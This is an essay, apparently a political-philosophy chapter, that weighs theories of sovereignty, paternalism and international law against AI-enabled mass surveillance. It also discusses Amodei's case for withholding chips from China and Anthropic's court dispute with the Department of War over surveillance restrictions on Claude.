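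AI-enabled monitoring is also barely a decade old anywhere, so it is unclear how it could "fit" a tradition. Its defenders might point to older practices such as *baojia*, a system Chinese governments used from the eleventh century that made groups of households answer for each other's conduct. But being watched by neighbours who knew you is not much like being watched by software, and many Chinese people hated *baojia*.

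### Whether the presumption protects people or their rulers

Walzer's critics thought he had ended up defending states at the expense of the people in them. The philosopher Gerald Doppelt complained that he ranked the rights of existing states above those of individuals, and asked why a civil war decided by who has more guns counts as self-determination just because all the guns are local. David Luban, also a philosopher, proposed that a war can be just if it defends "socially basic" rights, meaning security and subsistence, and does not do more harm than good. The political theorist Charles Beitz denied that states are self-contained enough to claim protection from intervention, because countries constantly affect one another's politics. Richard Wasserstrom asked how an attack aimed narrowly at a tyrant could take anything from people who had already lost their rights.

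Walzer answers that rights determine who may decide, as well as what people should have. He uses the example of Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza dictatorship in 1978. They then spent months winning over other groups, and had to make promises to those groups about the government the rebels would form. They won in 1979. If a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, the bargaining would have ended early, and the new government would have owed its position to foreigners instead of Nicaraguans. Walzer says that individuals need political communities of their own before anyone can enforce their rights. He objects to outsiders using armies to enforce those rights, but not to outsiders arguing for them.

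In *The Romance of the Nation-State* (1980), Luban objected that a tyranny may fit its people only the way a boot fits a face it has been standing on.

Much of the argument about surveillance depends on whether a state needs its citizens' genuine consent to control them. Wasserstrom thought it unrealistic to suppose that a modern state does. Walzer responded that soldiers and police come from families and neighbourhoods, and won't fight for long for a government that nobody supports. If so, a government's survival is some evidence of fit. That was a fair reply in 1980, and Lian makes a similar point about autocrats who use AI. But if software lets a government manage with fewer people, and watch those people more closely, its survival is weaker evidence of support. Walzer's presumption would then rest almost entirely on foreigners' lack of knowledge about the society.

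Outsiders are still unsure how much the Chinese public supports its rulers. Estimates of how far survey respondents exaggerate their support run from about 4 to about 30 percentage points. Outsiders with such poor evidence should be slow to invade. The same doubt seems a weaker objection to milder measures, and Walzer does not rule out all diplomatic and economic pressure, though he admits that it is difficult to say where acceptable pressure ends.

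### Rawls on decent peoples

The philosopher John Rawls offers non-liberal societies more than Walzer does, but sets stricter conditions. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls asks liberal societies to tolerate "decent" peoples, which means treating them as equals and not using military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make them change. Walzer argues for restraint largely because foreigners know too little about a society, whereas Rawls thinks decent institutions deserve respect even from someone who understands them perfectly. He also expects decent societies to reform more readily if others respect them, and to become resentful if others don't.

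For Rawls, a decent society must be peaceful. Its laws must protect human rights and create real moral duties instead of mere commands, and its judges must sincerely and reasonably believe that those laws serve everyone's good. It needn't hold elections, but it must have what he calls a decent consultation hierarchy, in which bodies representing every group take part in decisions. His imaginary example is Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices, but the government lets people of other faiths practise freely and consults them.

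Three features of this procedure matter for a monitored society:

- Everyone belongs to a group that the government consults, and the consultation can affect the result.
- People may dissent, and officials must answer the objection on its merits. They can't dismiss critics as incompetent. Critics who are still unsatisfied may object again, and officials owe them a fuller answer.
- People may leave the country, with help where that is feasible.

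A government could claim that it consults its people by analysing their messages and complaints, and it might learn a great deal about what they want. Rawls anticipates something similar when he notes that a Caliph's consultations were often meant to get a commitment of loyalty from his subjects, and sometimes to find out how strong the opposition was. Rawls does not have that kind of consultation in mind. People who don't know that anyone is listening have no chance to make an argument, and nobody is obliged to reply to them.

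How much monitoring a decent people may carry out is less clear. Rawls's short list of human rights covers life, liberty, personal property and equal treatment of similar cases, but not privacy. A footnote adds Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), subject to questions of interpretation, and Article 12 forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. Free expression and peaceful assembly are in Articles 19 and 20, outside that range. So a decent people might have to protect its members' letters from arbitrary searches without having to give them a full right to publish what they write.

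According to the philosopher Catherine Audard, critics have attacked Rawls from both sides. Some find his conditions too lax about individual rights, while others, such as John Gray, think they press liberal ideas on everyone. Rawls leaves open whether decent hierarchies could last, and accepts that if they nearly always ended up oppressing people, this would make the case for democracy. Heavy surveillance would increase the danger of oppression, because officials who are required to answer critics could use surveillance records to keep most critics from speaking up.

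### What earns a state the right to be left alone

Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman argue in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009) that a state earns the right to self-determination by adequately protecting the human rights of its own people and respecting everyone else's. Outsiders then have no right to overrule its decisions, even bad ones. Altman and Wellman compare this to parents whose neighbours know more about education. The neighbours might choose a better school, but they would wrong the parents by taking over the choice. Foreigners who override a legitimate state similarly wrong its members, rather than the state as a separate entity.

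This answers much of the complaint against Walzer, because a government that abuses its people loses the protection. But the theory also makes war much easier to justify. Altman and Wellman would allow armed intervention against any illegitimate state if the likely harm to human rights is not out of proportion to the violations the intervention would prevent. They think most existing states have no right against such intervention. In practice, the condition about harm would be nearly the only restraint, and governments planning invasions have tended to be optimistic about how much harm they will cause.

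The two philosophers deny that there is a human right to democracy. Anna Stilz disagrees with them in effect, though her question is what gives a state its rights over territory. Stilz's *Nations, States, and Territory* (2011) sets four conditions:

- The state runs an effective system of law governing property there.
- Its people have a legitimate claim to live there.
- It rules in their name, by protecting basic rights and letting them take part in politics.
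- It did not usurp the territory.

In later work Stilz defends a state's right to make some unjust decisions, because its members have an interest in settling such matters through a fair procedure of their own. This argument applies well to surveillance. Foreigners can think a camera network unjust and still owe respect to the vote that approved it. Because they owe that respect to the procedure, a government that skipped the vote can't claim it.

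The theories differ over the rights that surveillance is most likely to threaten:

| Does a state need to protect this to be left alone? | Rawls | Altman and Wellman | Stilz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Probably | Yes | If it is a basic right |
| Free expression and assembly | Only a right to dissent | Yes | If they are basic rights |
| A part in political decisions | Through consultation | No | Yes |

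### What international law forbids

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter (1945) bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Security Council takes enforcement action. Governments often cite it against foreign critics, but it restricts only the UN. The range of matters that count as domestic has also shrunk. An international court held in 1923 that whether a matter is domestic depends on what a state has agreed with others, so a government that signs a treaty on privacy can no longer claim that privacy is purely a domestic matter.

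The two main human rights covenants of 1966 share the same Article 1, which gives all peoples the right of self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status". China has ratified the covenant on economic and social rights but not the one on civil and political rights, and the United States has done the reverse, so Article 1 binds both countries. The right belongs to peoples, and "freely" would mean very little if it covered whatever a government decided for them. But the article doesn't describe a procedure for making the choice, and no court enforces it against governments that hold no elections.

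The rule against intervention between states comes mainly from custom. The International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) is the leading judgment on it. After the Sandinistas took power, the United States armed and trained rebels against them and mined Nicaragua's harbours. The Court found both unlawful. An act is a prohibited intervention if it coerces a state on a matter the state may decide freely, such as its political system. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua of moving towards a totalitarian communist dictatorship, but the Court held that this would not justify intervention even if it were true.

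Coercion is obvious when a state uses force, but much less so when it restricts trade. The United States had also stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and finally banned trade altogether. The International Court of Justice did not regard these steps as unlawful intervention, although the trade ban broke a treaty between the two countries. The Court said that a state need not continue trading unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it to.

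A country that refuses to export chips for a camera network is therefore probably acting lawfully. Public criticism is lawful too, since the Court accepted that the United States could form its own view of human rights in Nicaragua. Threatening to cut off a country's credit unless it switches the cameras off is harder to classify. A 1970 UN declaration forbids economic measures that coerce a state into giving up its sovereign rights, and China and many developing countries cite it to condemn unilateral sanctions. Western governments say such sanctions are lawful, and the Court has never defined precisely when economic pressure becomes unlawful.

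The Court said that where treaties protect human rights, the bodies set up by those treaties should monitor them, and that force is not a suitable way to do so. Governments are therefore not free to abuse people under the judgment, but the monitoring bodies can be weak. When the Court observed that the American system had worked in Nicaragua's case, it meant that a commission had visited and written two reports.

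### Limits that a people accepted in advance

The Court also held that a state can bind itself on domestic questions, even on whether to hold free elections. Agreeing to a limit is one way of using sovereignty. Switzerland and Britain joined the European Convention and agreed to let the European Court of Human Rights review their laws. This meets Cobden's condition that the state must consent, and it answers the complaint that the European Court is a foreign power overruling voters.

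A state's international commitment doesn't entitle every other state to enforce it. The United States argued that Nicaragua had promised the Organization of American States to hold elections, and the International Court of Justice replied that only the organisation could have monitored such a promise. Similarly, Switzerland's membership of the European Convention on Human Rights gives the United States no right to punish it over cable monitoring.

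Critics can object that governments usually sign human rights treaties without a popular vote. Swiss voters had no referendum on joining the European Convention on Human Rights in 1974, but in 2018 they rejected a proposal to put their own constitution above it. Their acceptance is therefore better documented than most. The objection is stronger where the public has never had such a vote.

Whether a state can leave a treaty also matters. A member can quit the European Convention with six months' notice. The covenant on civil and political rights has no exit clause, and when North Korea tried to withdraw in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee said it could not, because the rights belonged to the people living there. Mill objected to contracts in which people give up all their later choices. A treaty that no state can leave resembles such a contract, but one that protects people who speak against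 their government helps to keep those choices open.

Treaties offer the least protection against governments that intend to watch their critics, because those governments can decline to ratify them, as China has done with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, or leave the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights, as Russia did.

### Three monitored states

Imagine three countries with identical equipment, including cameras that match faces and a database that links them to phone and payment records:

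- **Ardenia** held a referendum after a free campaign, and 58% voted for the system. Its courts can still restrict it, and voters can still repeal it.
- **Belmark** has no elections. Its government installed the system without asking anyone, but 70% of people sincerely approve. The police do not imprison or threaten critics.
- **Corvia** uses the system against a minority that makes up 8% of the population. It flags people who pray or phone relatives abroad, and the police have detained tens of thousands of them in labour camps. Most of the majority approve.

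| Position | Ardenia | Belmark | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Leave alone | Leave alone | Usually leave alone, unless foreigners are propping up the government |
| Walzer | No force | No force | Force possible if the camps amount to slavery |
| Luban | No force | No force | Force if proportionate |
| Rawls | Tolerate as an equal | No sanctions, but not an equal | Sanctions, and force in grave cases |
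| Altman and Wellman | Leave alone | Leave alone | Force if proportionate |
| Stilz | Strong claim | Weak claim | No good claim |
| International law | No coercion, but treaty courts may review the system | No coercion | No force without the Security Council, but criticism and refusing to trade are lawful |

Every position protects Ardenia from coercion, but none requires foreigners to admire the system or supply parts for it. Rawls would still object to a refusal meant to force Ardenia to change. The 42% who voted no must rely mainly on Ardenia's own courts and on any foreign court that Ardenia has accepted.

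The theorists disagree most about Belmark. Walzer would see a fit between the people and their government. Altman and Wellman would ask only whether rights are secure. Rawls would call it a "benevolent absolutism", a society that respects most human rights but gives its people no meaningful part in decisions. In his view, respect for human rights is enough to rule out forceful intervention, including economic sanctions, but Belmark is still not well-ordered. Stilz's theory gives Belmark less protection, but that doesn't mean any particular foreigner may intervene.

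These answers assume that Belmark leaves its critics alone. If the police began using the database to warn off anyone who organised a petition, Altman and Wellman would have to reconsider, because they count free expression and assembly among the rights a state must protect. Outsiders would often struggle to notice the change, since critics silenced by fear look much like critics who are content. Outsiders could reasonably press the government to hold a vote or a genuine consultation. This is a much smaller demand than removing the cameras, and it carries little risk for the government if 70% really do approve.

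Mill's rule is hardest to defend in Corvia. He wanted people to prove that they valued freedom by winning it, but 8% of a population, however much they value freedom, can't defeat an army that the other 92% support. Walzer's exception for communities in revolt doesn't help this minority much, because the monitoring exists to stop a revolt from starting. They would have to rely on the exception for slavery, which Walzer thought it reasonable to extend to people who are slaves in effect if not in law, as many black South Africans then described themselves.

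Even where a theory permits force against Corvia, the likely deaths may rule it out, and certainly would if Corvia had nuclear weapons. Legal bodies can investigate, but they depend on governments. China joined the convention against racial discrimination in 1981, so its treatment of the Uyghurs was never a purely domestic matter. Yet in October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the UN's report on Xinjiang.

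The principle of self-determination, which Corvia's government would no doubt cite against its critics, may count against the government itself. The minority may be a people too, with its own language, history and homeland. In 1998 Canada's Supreme Court, advising on whether Quebec could secede, explained that a people normally exercises self-determination within an existing state, by taking a real part in how that state is governed. Corvia denies the minority a real part in its government.

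## When preventing surveillance is paternalism, and when it is not

Ardenia, the imaginary country where 58% voted for face-matching cameras after a free campaign, has a strong claim to be left alone. A foreign government that still wants to stop the cameras is being paternalistic if its reason is that Ardenians will regret them, but not if its reason is that they will hurt the 42% who voted no, that they make Ardenia more dangerous to its neighbours, or that foreign companies should have no part in them.

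### Stopping someone at an unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and the man understands the risk, the official should warn him and let him cross.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). He rejected hard paternalism, but would let the state stop people from harming themselves if their choice is substantially involuntary, or while it finds out whether it is. The more dangerous the choice and the harder it is to reverse, the more evidence the state may require that it is voluntary. Feinberg doubted that this was paternalism, since it protects people only from choices that aren't truly their own.

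By this standard, a permanent archive of everyone's movements needs far more evidence of consent than a one-year trial of cameras in a shopping street. A supplier that delays delivery until after a referendum is acting like the official at the bridge. If it still refuses to deliver after an informed vote because it thinks the voters chose badly, its motive is hard paternalism.

### Who could check a nation's choice

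Feinberg compared a person's authority over their own life to a state's sovereignty over its territory, which gives some basis for applying his theory to states. But the official at the bridge needs to ask only one person one question. Checking whether a nation chose freely means finding out what the news reported, whether opponents could campaign safely, whether the count was honest and whether voters can change their minds later. That could take years, and the people questioned may be under surveillance themselves, which could make their answers unreliable.

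The country's own courts and electoral commission know the most about whether its people freely chose surveillance, and in Ardenia they are probably good enough to judge. In Belmark, the government installed the same system without asking anyone, and it also appoints the judges, so they may not be independent. A foreign government may have its own reasons for wanting a particular answer, and the company selling the cameras gets paid only if the choice is judged to be free.

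International bodies have checked national choices before. In 1969 Indonesia picked just over a thousand delegates to vote on whether West Papua should remain part of the country. They voted unanimously to stay, and the UN General Assembly merely took note of the result. In 1999 the UN itself organised a vote in East Timor, where 78.5% rejected autonomy within Indonesia. The UN could run a fair ballot, but it couldn't make it safe to vote against the government. Militias backed by the Indonesian army killed more than a thousand people that year, many of them after the result.

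Both votes also needed Indonesia's agreement. A government that turns observers away gives some reason to doubt its claims about consent, but it may just resent foreign inspectors. Under Feinberg's theory, outsiders can't conclude that the population didn't consent just because they were unable to check.

### When some people harm others

Suppose ten hikers vote six to four to cross an unsafe bridge, and the six then tie the other four to their rope. Stopping them to protect the four isn't paternalism, though stopping them to protect the six might be. Surveillance is usually more like this than like Mill's example of a single traveller crossing an unsafe bridge, because the cameras film everyone, including people who opposed them.

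But this makes it too easy to escape the charge of paternalism. Nearly every law has opponents who lost the vote, so a foreign government could overrule almost any law and claim to be protecting them. To answer the charge, it needs to point to a harm they could object to even if they accept majority rule. Spending a night in a cell for organising a petition is such a harm, but being filmed at a junction probably isn't.

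A foreign government can test whether it is acting for the dissenters by asking whether it would still act if every resident wanted the cameras. If it would, it has some other motive.

An outside power should also find out what the dissenters want, since measures meant to help them often hurt them too. In 1959 Albert Luthuli, president of the African National Congress, supported a boycott of South African goods and said that black South Africans were willing to endure the hardships it would bring. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, a Zulu leader, later opposed sanctions because black workers would lose their jobs. When a persecuted group is divided, outsiders can't claim to be just carrying out its wishes. But if they ignore its members' wishes altogether, they are being paternalistic towards the people they say they are protecting.

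### Four grounds for acting

The reason an outsider gives determines what it has to prove:

| Ground for acting | What the outsider has to show | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| The choosers' own good | They did not understand the choice or could not refuse | A vote that followed censorship or threats |
| Protection of dissenters | The system harms them in ways that go beyond losing a vote | Corvia, which uses its cameras to find and detain a minority |
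| Harm to other countries | The system makes attacks or interference abroad more likely | A country that tracks its exiles overseas |
| Refusal to take part | The supplier's product would help to do something it considers wrong | Any of the three imaginary countries |

Belmark doesn't fit the first ground well, because its people never made a choice that anyone could override. An outsider who opposes the cameras there is overriding the government, but is still going against the wishes of the 70% who like them.

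Evidence for one ground doesn't support the others. Proof that Corvia persecutes a minority doesn't show that it will attack its neighbours. A supplier's objection to taking part justifies keeping its own products out of Corvia, but not sinking a ship that carries another supplier's products.

### From refusing to sell to using force

The measures available to outsiders also differ in how far they override a population's choice:

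| Measure | What the population can still do | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | Build the system, buy it elsewhere or do without | The supplier's own objection |
| Giving information | Everything it could do before, knowing more | Very little, since people can ignore it |
| Conditions on a new benefit | Turn down the offer and be no worse off | A connection between the benefit and the condition |
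| Sanctions | Keep the system and pay for it | Serious harm to dissenters or other countries |
| Force | Very little until the fighting ends | An attack, or atrocities such as massacre or enslavement |

The order of the first two is debatable, because refusing to sell removes an option and giving information doesn't. But a population that voted for the cameras might also have voted to block foreign news. Sending the news in anyway would override that part of its choice, though it would also help people reconsider it.

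Conditions and sanctions can look alike. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by asking whether a proposal leaves people worse off than they would normally expect to be. If the EU offers Belmark membership in return for independent courts, Belmark can decline and carry on as before. But a donor's threat to stop funding Belmark's hospitals after 20 years works like a sanction, even if the donor calls it a condition, because patients will suffer if Belmark refuses the donor's terms.

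The ranking measures only how far each method overrides choice. A blockade that keeps out medicine could kill more people than a small raid on a police computer centre.

### Whether refusing to sell overrides anything

Ardenians voted for cameras, but their vote could not oblige foreigners to make the cameras. If a supplier refuses, Ardenians still have the same cameras, laws and money as before, so by Nozick's test the refusal is not a threat.

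A supplier's refusal may be harder to defend once a system is running. If Ardenia's hospitals use the same software to identify unconscious patients, a supplier that suddenly stops updating it makes Ardenians worse off than they had reason to expect. The supplier could avoid most of this harm by giving a year's notice, or by refusing before the first sale. A refusal also matters more if nobody else sells the product. Ardenia can buy cameras elsewhere if one maker refuses, but it may have no alternative if every country that makes advanced chips agrees not to sell them.

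A refusal can be paternalistic even if it doesn't interfere with anyone. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalism depends partly on motive. Suppose someone asks a friend to help put up shelves, and he refuses because he thinks she relies on others too much. He has substituted his judgement about her life for hers. A company that won't sell cameras to Ardenia because it thinks Ardenians are better off without them treats them the same way. If it refuses because it doesn't want to help the police track people, it isn't being paternalistic, because it is making a decision about its own conduct.

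Export bans differ because they also override the seller's choice. Gerald Dworkin called it "impure" paternalism when the state restricts some people to protect others, for example by stopping companies from making cigarettes for the good of smokers. A ban on selling cameras to Ardenia for Ardenians' own good would be impure paternalism imposed by a government they did not elect.

Suppliers often reply that refusing is pointless if a competitor will make the sale. Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, and a more eager chemist will take it if he refuses. Williams thought the other chemist's willingness couldn't settle whether George should accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. The excuse also fails for suppliers as a group. If five companies could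 each do the work alone, one company's refusal would change nothing, but a refusal by all five would stop the project.

### Amodei's case for withholding chips

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, uses several of these grounds at once. It concerns "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies. A government that controlled such AI might be able to read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so openly.

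Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, and says that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer and that they have no voice in what their government does. If that is right, stopping the party from building a heavy surveillance system would not override a choice the people made. But the lack of elections alone does not show that they would reject such a system, since many Chinese people seem to approve of the cameras they already have.

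Amodei proposes several measures:

- Democracies should not sell China chips, the tools for making them, or data centres. Amodei says that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and expects those years to be the critical ones.
- Democracies should strengthen their own defences with AI, and help their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".
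- They should also limit themselves. Amodei considers mass surveillance of a country's own people "entirely illegitimate".
- They should then use those limits as a precedent for an international taboo. In some cases, Amodei argues, large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should count as a crime against humanity.

These measures rank very differently. Withholding chips is a refusal to sell, although it would do far less to prevent face matching than to hinder the analysis of everybody's conversations. Secretly disrupting another country's government overrides far more of that country's choices and might be unlawful intervention if it amounts to coercion, so it needs a much better justification.

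Making surveillance a crime against humanity would change the law. The 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court lists acts such as murder, enslavement and persecution when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. It does not mention surveillance. Corvia's use of cameras to fill labour camps could be evidence of crimes already on the list. Ardenia's cameras would become criminal only under a new rule, and no referendum could then make them legal. Amodei's words "in some cases" leave room to exempt Ardenia, but they don't define which cases would be crimes.

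Amodei also mentions a stronger position, that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists.

### Patel's objection and Amodei's replies

In the February 2026 podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked why China and the United States shouldn't both have a country of geniuses. Amodei said that the two sides might not know whose AI would win a fight, which could make war more likely, and that governments might use AI to oppress their own people. Patel called this a "fully general argument" against letting the technology spread at all.

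Amodei answered that it would spread eventually but that the starting conditions mattered. He expected countries to negotiate rules and wanted democracies to have "the stronger hand" when they did. He said he was not proposing that the United States or a coalition of democracies simply dictate the rules.

Patel then quoted the sentence about autocracy. He said it seemed to mean that the Chinese Communist Party could not continue to exist, and that the leading laboratory or country should get to decide which kinds of government are allowed.

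Amodei replied that he "wasn't necessarily endorsing that view". He held a weaker one, that "we should try to check [authoritarian governments] and limit their power". He agreed that the interventionist version "has exactly all the problems you say". If democracies committed to overthrowing every authoritarian government, those governments would act now to protect themselves, which could cause instability. He said he "was exploring such views" and that the interventionist one might turn out to be right or "too extreme".

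Amodei neither endorsed nor ruled out the most interventionist view. He said authoritarianism might become "a graver thing" with advanced AI, and hoped dictatorships would become "morally obsolete", as feudalism did after industrialisation. Patel pointed out that the same history could mean democracy would be the system to disappear, and Amodei agreed that it could go either way.

Patel also defended sharing technology with authoritarian countries. In the 1970s and 1980s other countries chose to engage with China, and more than a billion people became much richer than they would otherwise have been. Isolation might not have made China democratic, since it has not made North Korea democratic. The North Korean government might need only a mediocre AI to control its people, in which case withholding the best systems would deny them the benefits without freeing them.

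Amodei suggested that democracies could sell authoritarian countries the benefits of AI, such as cures it had helped to find, while withholding the chips and data centres that could be used for control. He also wondered whether everyone in such a country could have their own AI model to protect them from surveillance. He admitted that similar hopes for social media had been disappointed, but thought the idea was worth another try.

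When Patel said that withholding chips would still hurt the Chinese people in some way, Amodei replied that powerful AI would make growth easy, but political freedom and a fair distribution of wealth would be hard to achieve. He thought policy should therefore concentrate on those. That might not reassure a Chinese patient whose hospital can't get enough computing power, especially if the growth comes later than Amodei expects.

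Patel's objection about who decides is much stronger against overthrowing governments than against refusing to sell them chips. A country that keeps its chips at home hasn't decided how China is governed. But Amodei also wants the chips to give democracies a stronger position in later negotiations, and using the refusal to bargain starts to look like setting conditions for China. Whether that is justified depends partly on what the democracies demand. Asking China not to use AI against other countries would be much easier to defend than asking it to change its form of government.

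### Whether repression at home threatens other countries

Critics of the essay reply that authoritarianism concerns how a country treats its own people, and does not by itself make the country dangerous to others. Americans worried about their own safety, they say, should ask whether China is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. They add that treating China as an enemy could help make it one, because of the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which then prepares in turn.

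Heavy surveillance at home does not by itself seem to show that a country threatens others. The police in Belmark could read every message in the country without any plans to invade anyone, so an outsider who claims self-defence needs evidence about what Belmark does abroad. But Amodei infers a threat from capability as well as repression. He argues that powerful AI could give one country decisive military power, leaving others dependent on its restraint. That argument would also apply to a democracy with the same lead. Amodei accepts that democracies could abuse such systems, but considers democracies safer because they usually have safeguards.

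Amodei has a commercial interest in the question, because Anthropic's Chinese competitors would be stronger if they had more chips. He writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He told Patel that the company's revenue had reached $9–10 billion in 2025, so the lost revenue was probably a few per cent of a year's sales. Giving it up is some evidence that he means what he says about China, but a company can sincerely hold a view that also helps its business. Chip makers that want to sell to China have the opposite interest, so the claims about chips should rest on evidence from people who don't profit either way.

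### The charge of hypocrisy

Governments that criticise foreign surveillance often monitor their own people. American police photograph number plates, and European intelligence agencies intercept communications in bulk. Amodei notes that the US government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. An official in Belmark could reasonably ask why the American or British government should lecture other countries about surveillance.

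The criticism can still be correct, just as a smoker can truthfully say that smoking causes cancer. But the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 2006 that people can lose the standing to condemn something they do themselves, even if the condemnation is true. Hypocrisy therefore weakens public blame more than it weakens the publication of facts, which people can judge for themselves whoever supplies them. It also seriously hinders efforts to create an international taboo, because other governments won't accept a rule that its proponents ignore. Amodei's plan takes account of this by starting with limits on democracies.

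Democracies can answer this charge by saying that their monitoring is different because voters and courts can restrain it. League City's residents voted their cameras out, and Swiss judges found that their country's cable monitoring violated basic rights. The answer is good where the restraint works, but the Swiss monitoring was still running a year after the judgment. The charge is stronger against a democracy that exempts itself from review than against one that only owns cameras.

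Foreign intelligence is harder to justify by consent than domestic surveillance. Amodei opposes using AI for mass surveillance at home but supports using it for lawful foreign intelligence. People abroad have no vote on what American agencies read, so they have consented even less than Americans. One defence is that a person's own government can jail them or take their job, while a foreign agency usually can't. Another is that countries need to learn about threats from abroad. Those reasons support watching a foreign army more than collecting the messages of millions of ordinary foreigners, and they would also justify Chinese spying on Americans.

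### Whether a company may refuse its own elected government

Anthropic refused to let the US government use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans, which led to two court cases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited such surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

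On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work.

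The two courts reached opposite results under different laws:

| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the department, 2–1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | No access once the department is running it | Shapes each new version through training |

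The argument for the government is that voters elected the president, not Anthropic. The appeals court's majority held that the president and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military can't rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. After an Anthropic executive asked about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, Pentagon officials feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and said it had no remote "kill switch".

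The department has also said it doesn't intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mainly about who gets to decide. But a contract might bind the next secretary, which a statement of present intentions would not do.

Amodei argued for Anthropic that some forms of mass surveillance are lawful only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. He accepted that the department could choose another contractor, and offered to help with the switch. An elected government also doesn't speak for voters on every question. Americans had not voted on letting AI monitor them, and Congress could set the limits by law if it wanted to take the decision away from companies.

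Both sides accept that the government may buy from somebody else, but they disagree about whether it may also punish a company that refuses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's majority, which held that the label depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

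Henderson's warning applies beyond this contract, because people can't count on a supplier to refuse to take part in surveillance if refusing could ruin the company. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so Chinese companies have much less room to refuse than Anthropic did.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it. Patel, who had challenged Amodei over China, joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

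If a company may refuse its own government, it may surely refuse Ardenia's, to which it owes no duty as a citizen. But Anthropic did more than refuse, because it wanted to sell Claude while limiting how the buyer used it. A supplier that sold cameras to Ardenia on similar terms would have a continuing say in how Ardenia's police operate. Ardenia can turn the offer down as long as other companies sell something comparable.

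If only two or three companies could supply the best systems, their terms would begin to work like laws nobody had voted for. Amodei lists AI companies among the possible abusers of powerful AI, and notes that they lack the legitimacy of a state. Ardenia's voters would at least know what limits they faced if suppliers published their restrictions before the referendum and applied the same ones to every government, including the suppliers' own.
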